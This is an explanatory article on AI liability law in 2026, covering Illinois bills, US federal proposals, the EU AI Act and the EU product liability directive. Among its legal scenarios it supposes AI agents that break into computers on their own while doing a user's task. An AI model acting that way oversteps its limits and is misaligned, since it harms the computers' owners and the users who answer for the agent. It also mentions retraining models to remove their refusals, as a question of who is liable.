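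But a company can publish a protocol without following it. A developer might promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, and then an overworked team might run only half of the tests on a new release and miss a weakness that a terrorist later uses. The developer would probably keep its immunity, because it published its protocol and was careless rather than reckless.

The protocol might have helped victims in a more extreme case. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and a company that describes a risk in its own protocol can hardly deny knowing about it. If executives had ordered the team to skip the tests, the published promise would be strong evidence against them. Victims would still need to learn of the order, and a court might dismiss their case before they could see the company's internal records.

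A developer could also qualify for the immunity by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for the most capable models, or by signing an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for testing. Both routes involved some outside checking and were better than publication alone, but neither was necessary because a developer could qualify by publishing on a web page.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior points out that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind. She expects intent to be very hard to prove in cases involving AI.

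### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its policy team, testified that different state rules could create friction "without meaningfully improving safety". Anthropic opposed it, and told Munis that a transparency law shouldn't provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic was promoting a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have required a public safety plan and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

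Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, saw no reason to reduce the liability of existing AI companies. He said 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting them. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, especially on a question few people had thought about, but Cunningham seems to have reached a similar view of the politics, writing in April 2026 that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

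By then OpenAI was also emphasizing immunity less. It told Politico that it wanted a consistent safety framework, with penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York. The law Illinois eventually passed fits that description much better than SB 3444 does. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the state senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, which usually means a bill has missed a deadline.

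In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which applies to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. From 2028, developers must also pay for independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says this leaves about a year and a half to train enough auditors. An auditor can find half-finished tests that would not be visible in a published protocol.

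SB 315 doesn't let victims sue a developer just for violating it, but they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, so developers aren't immune. If an audit showed that a company had ignored its own safety plan, the victims' lawyers would want to show that evidence to a jury. Whether they can get it will depend on what the audit reports disclose and what courts order companies to hand over.

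### Liability even for careful developers

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

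Safeguards would then no longer be a defense for the developer, but they would still save it money by preventing accidents. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of harm a year without safeguards, and a $3 million safeguard reduces this to $2 million. If courts consider the safeguard reasonable care, a developer liable only for negligence would spend $3 million and owe nothing more. Under the CLAIM Act, it would also owe the remaining $2 million, for a total of $5 million, which is still less than the $10 million it would owe without the safeguard. Victims would receive compensation for the remaining harm without having to prove which safeguard was missing.

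The draft responds to a gap in existing law. The main American law against hacking requires intent, so it doesn't fit an agent that breaks into a computer on its own while doing an innocent task for its user. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He may be overstating this, since a victim could still try a negligence claim against the developer or deployer. But such claims often fail when the only loss is money.

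A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it hadn't reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. The safeguard is the standard of care, so a developer with reasonable limits would avoid liability under the bill. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by other senators for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models.

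Strict liability for developers alone could make deployers careless. A business that switches off an agent's confirmation step to save time has less to fear if victims always sue the developer. The developer could use a contract to make the business compensate it, but large developers may use the same contracts to shift liability for their own mistakes onto small customers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, says they already do this.

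The institute has written two model bills in response. One would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their most powerful systems, more or less the reverse of SB 3444. The other would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay a victim in full, but their final shares would depend on what each contributed to the harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. A deployer that switched off the confirmation step would therefore ultimately pay for that decision but not for a flaw in the model.

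### The talks in Washington

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Eastland also reports that there are few precedents for deciding who pays when a developer and a user have both shaped what an agent does.

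In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. It would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing such risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

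A federal duty of care could either strengthen lawsuits or end them, depending on which state laws it overrides. If Congress overrides only state AI statutes, courts could use the federal duty as a guide to reasonable care. If it also overrides state tort law, and only the government can enforce the duty, the bill would be another that trades safeguards for immunity.

Medical law has examples of both. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a heart catheter prevented a patient from suing its maker under state law, because the federal law on medical devices had a clause expressly overriding conflicting state requirements. A year later, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm keep her verdict against a drug company whose label the FDA had approved. The federal law on drugs had no such clause. Whether an AI bill overrides state law could therefore matter more to victims than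 the duty of care it imposes.

A House draft, the Great American AI Act, raises the same question. Trahan, who wrote the CLAIM Act, released it in June with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would require large developers to "publish and follow" safety plans and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). SB 3444 lacked the requirement to follow the plans. In exchange, the draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

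Another draft, the Trump America AI Act, would place a duty of care on deployers as well as developers. The bill would let states keep stronger protections and might leave much of their general consumer law untouched, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

| Proposal or law | What it asks of developers | Effect on suits against developers | Stage reached |
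|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan | Certification and yearly audits | No tort suits over misuse by others | Academic proposal |
| SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and a report | None for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless | Back in committee, May 2026 |
| SB 315 | Report incidents, undergo audits from 2028 | No new right to sue, no immunity | Signed, July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Publish and follow plans, undergo audits | Depends on how far it overrides state law | Draft, June 2026 |
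| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Reasonable limits on hacking skills | Liable if the limits are missing | Proposed |
| CLAIM Act | No particular safeguard | Liable even with reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |

### Europe gives each party its own duties

The EU's AI Act doesn't offer immunity for installing safeguards. It divides duties along the chain.

| Who | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
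| Developer of a general-purpose model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build on it | August 2025 |
| Developer of one of the most capable models | Also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | August 2025 |
| Seller of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool | Manage risks, including foreseeable misuse, and build in logs and human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
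| Business that uses a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Private person | None | |

Under the Act, a seller has to make human oversight possible, and the business using the system has to assign someone to do it. An employer can't defend itself to a regulator by saying that the tool had good filters, because the employer is responsible for overseeing the tool. The Act also requires developers to tell deployers what a model can and can't do, which corrects some of the ignorance that leads deployers to trust safeguards too much.

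The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The Act also relies mainly on regulators, who can fine companies but don't compensate victims. Compensation comes from other laws, including a new one that is about to take effect.

### Strict liability for defective software

EU countries must apply Directive 2024/2853 to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the directive is likely to make claims over defective AI software easier. Victims still have to prove a defect, their damage and a link between the two. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data.

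Under the directive, a court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. The preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behavior of a distracted machine operator or a child. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms would therefore face an obstacle in Europe too. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also take into account any failure to do so. A company that sells a separate safety filter could therefore be liable when the filter lets something dangerous through.

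Proving a defect in an AI model is hard for an outsider, so a court must presume one in four situations:

1. The maker doesn't hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
4. The case is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

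The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The second presumption connects safeguards to liability more directly than anything in the American proposals. If a medical AI system lacks a protection that the AI Act requires and a patient is hurt as a result, the patient can point to the missing protection, and the maker must then prove that the product was safe. Complying with the Act doesn't give the maker immunity in return, because a product can meet every rule and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, a victim can't use a breach of them to trigger the presumption until they apply.

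Under the directive, only the victim's own fault can reduce what a maker owes, so it also can't owe less by blaming someone else. In the Tesla case, the company owed only a third of the compensation because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. Under the directive, a victim who proved a defect could claim the entire loss from the carmaker, which would then have to recover the driver's share itself. European courts would probably have set a much lower total, though, and they rarely award punitive damages.

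### When the deployer becomes the manufacturer

A business that builds a product on someone else's model is a manufacturer under the directive, and the model is a component. If a defect in the model hurts someone, the victim can claim full compensation from either the business or the model's developer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that puts such software into its own product, so that company may have to pay for a defect it didn't create.

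A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially changing a product. Unless a more specific rule applies, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment didn't foresee and creates a new danger or makes an existing one worse. The deployer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change.

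Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests probably qualifies, unless the developer expected it. Switching off a filter through a setting the developer provides probably doesn't, because the developer must have foreseen that customers would use the setting. Similarly, the maker of the forklift with the removable guard stayed responsible because it had designed the machine to work with or without the guard.

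The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes over the model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. So a company that removes the safeguards and sells the result could be liable to victims as a manufacturer without having any of the model developer's duties to prevent the harm.

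American senators have proposed a similar rule in the AI LEAD Act, which mainly covers developers' liability. A deployer would share that liability if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

### The directive that Europe dropped

The new rules don't cover businesses that use an AI system without changing it. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such businesses in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

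Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to assess loan applications. The tool's instructions call for an employee to review every refusal, but the bank skips this step. The tool wrongly rejects a shop owner, who loses a profitable lease. The shop owner can't claim under the product liability directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses and the bank isn't the tool's manufacturer. Once the high-risk rules apply, a regulator could fine the bank for ignoring the instructions. But to get compensation, the shop owner would have to prove under national law that the bank was at fault and that its fault caused the refusal.

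The withdrawn directive would have helped with both. A court could have ordered the bank to disclose evidence about the system. If the shop owner had shown that the bank ignored the instructions, the court could have presumed that this led to the wrong decision. The EU has made it easier for victims to rely in court on a developer's breach of its safety duties, but it has no general equivalent for breaches by deployers. Data protection and discrimination law cover some cases, such as a tool that rejects people because of their ethnic origin, but they are little help to someone the tool has merely misjudged.

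National courts can fill some of the gap. The German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and that people know not to trust AI blindly (Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*). A court might likewise reject a bank's argument that its customers shouldn't have relied on its chatbot. But Google both built and used the model, so the ruling doesn't settle a deployer's liability for mistakes by another company's model. Courts in the other 26 EU countries also don't have to follow it.
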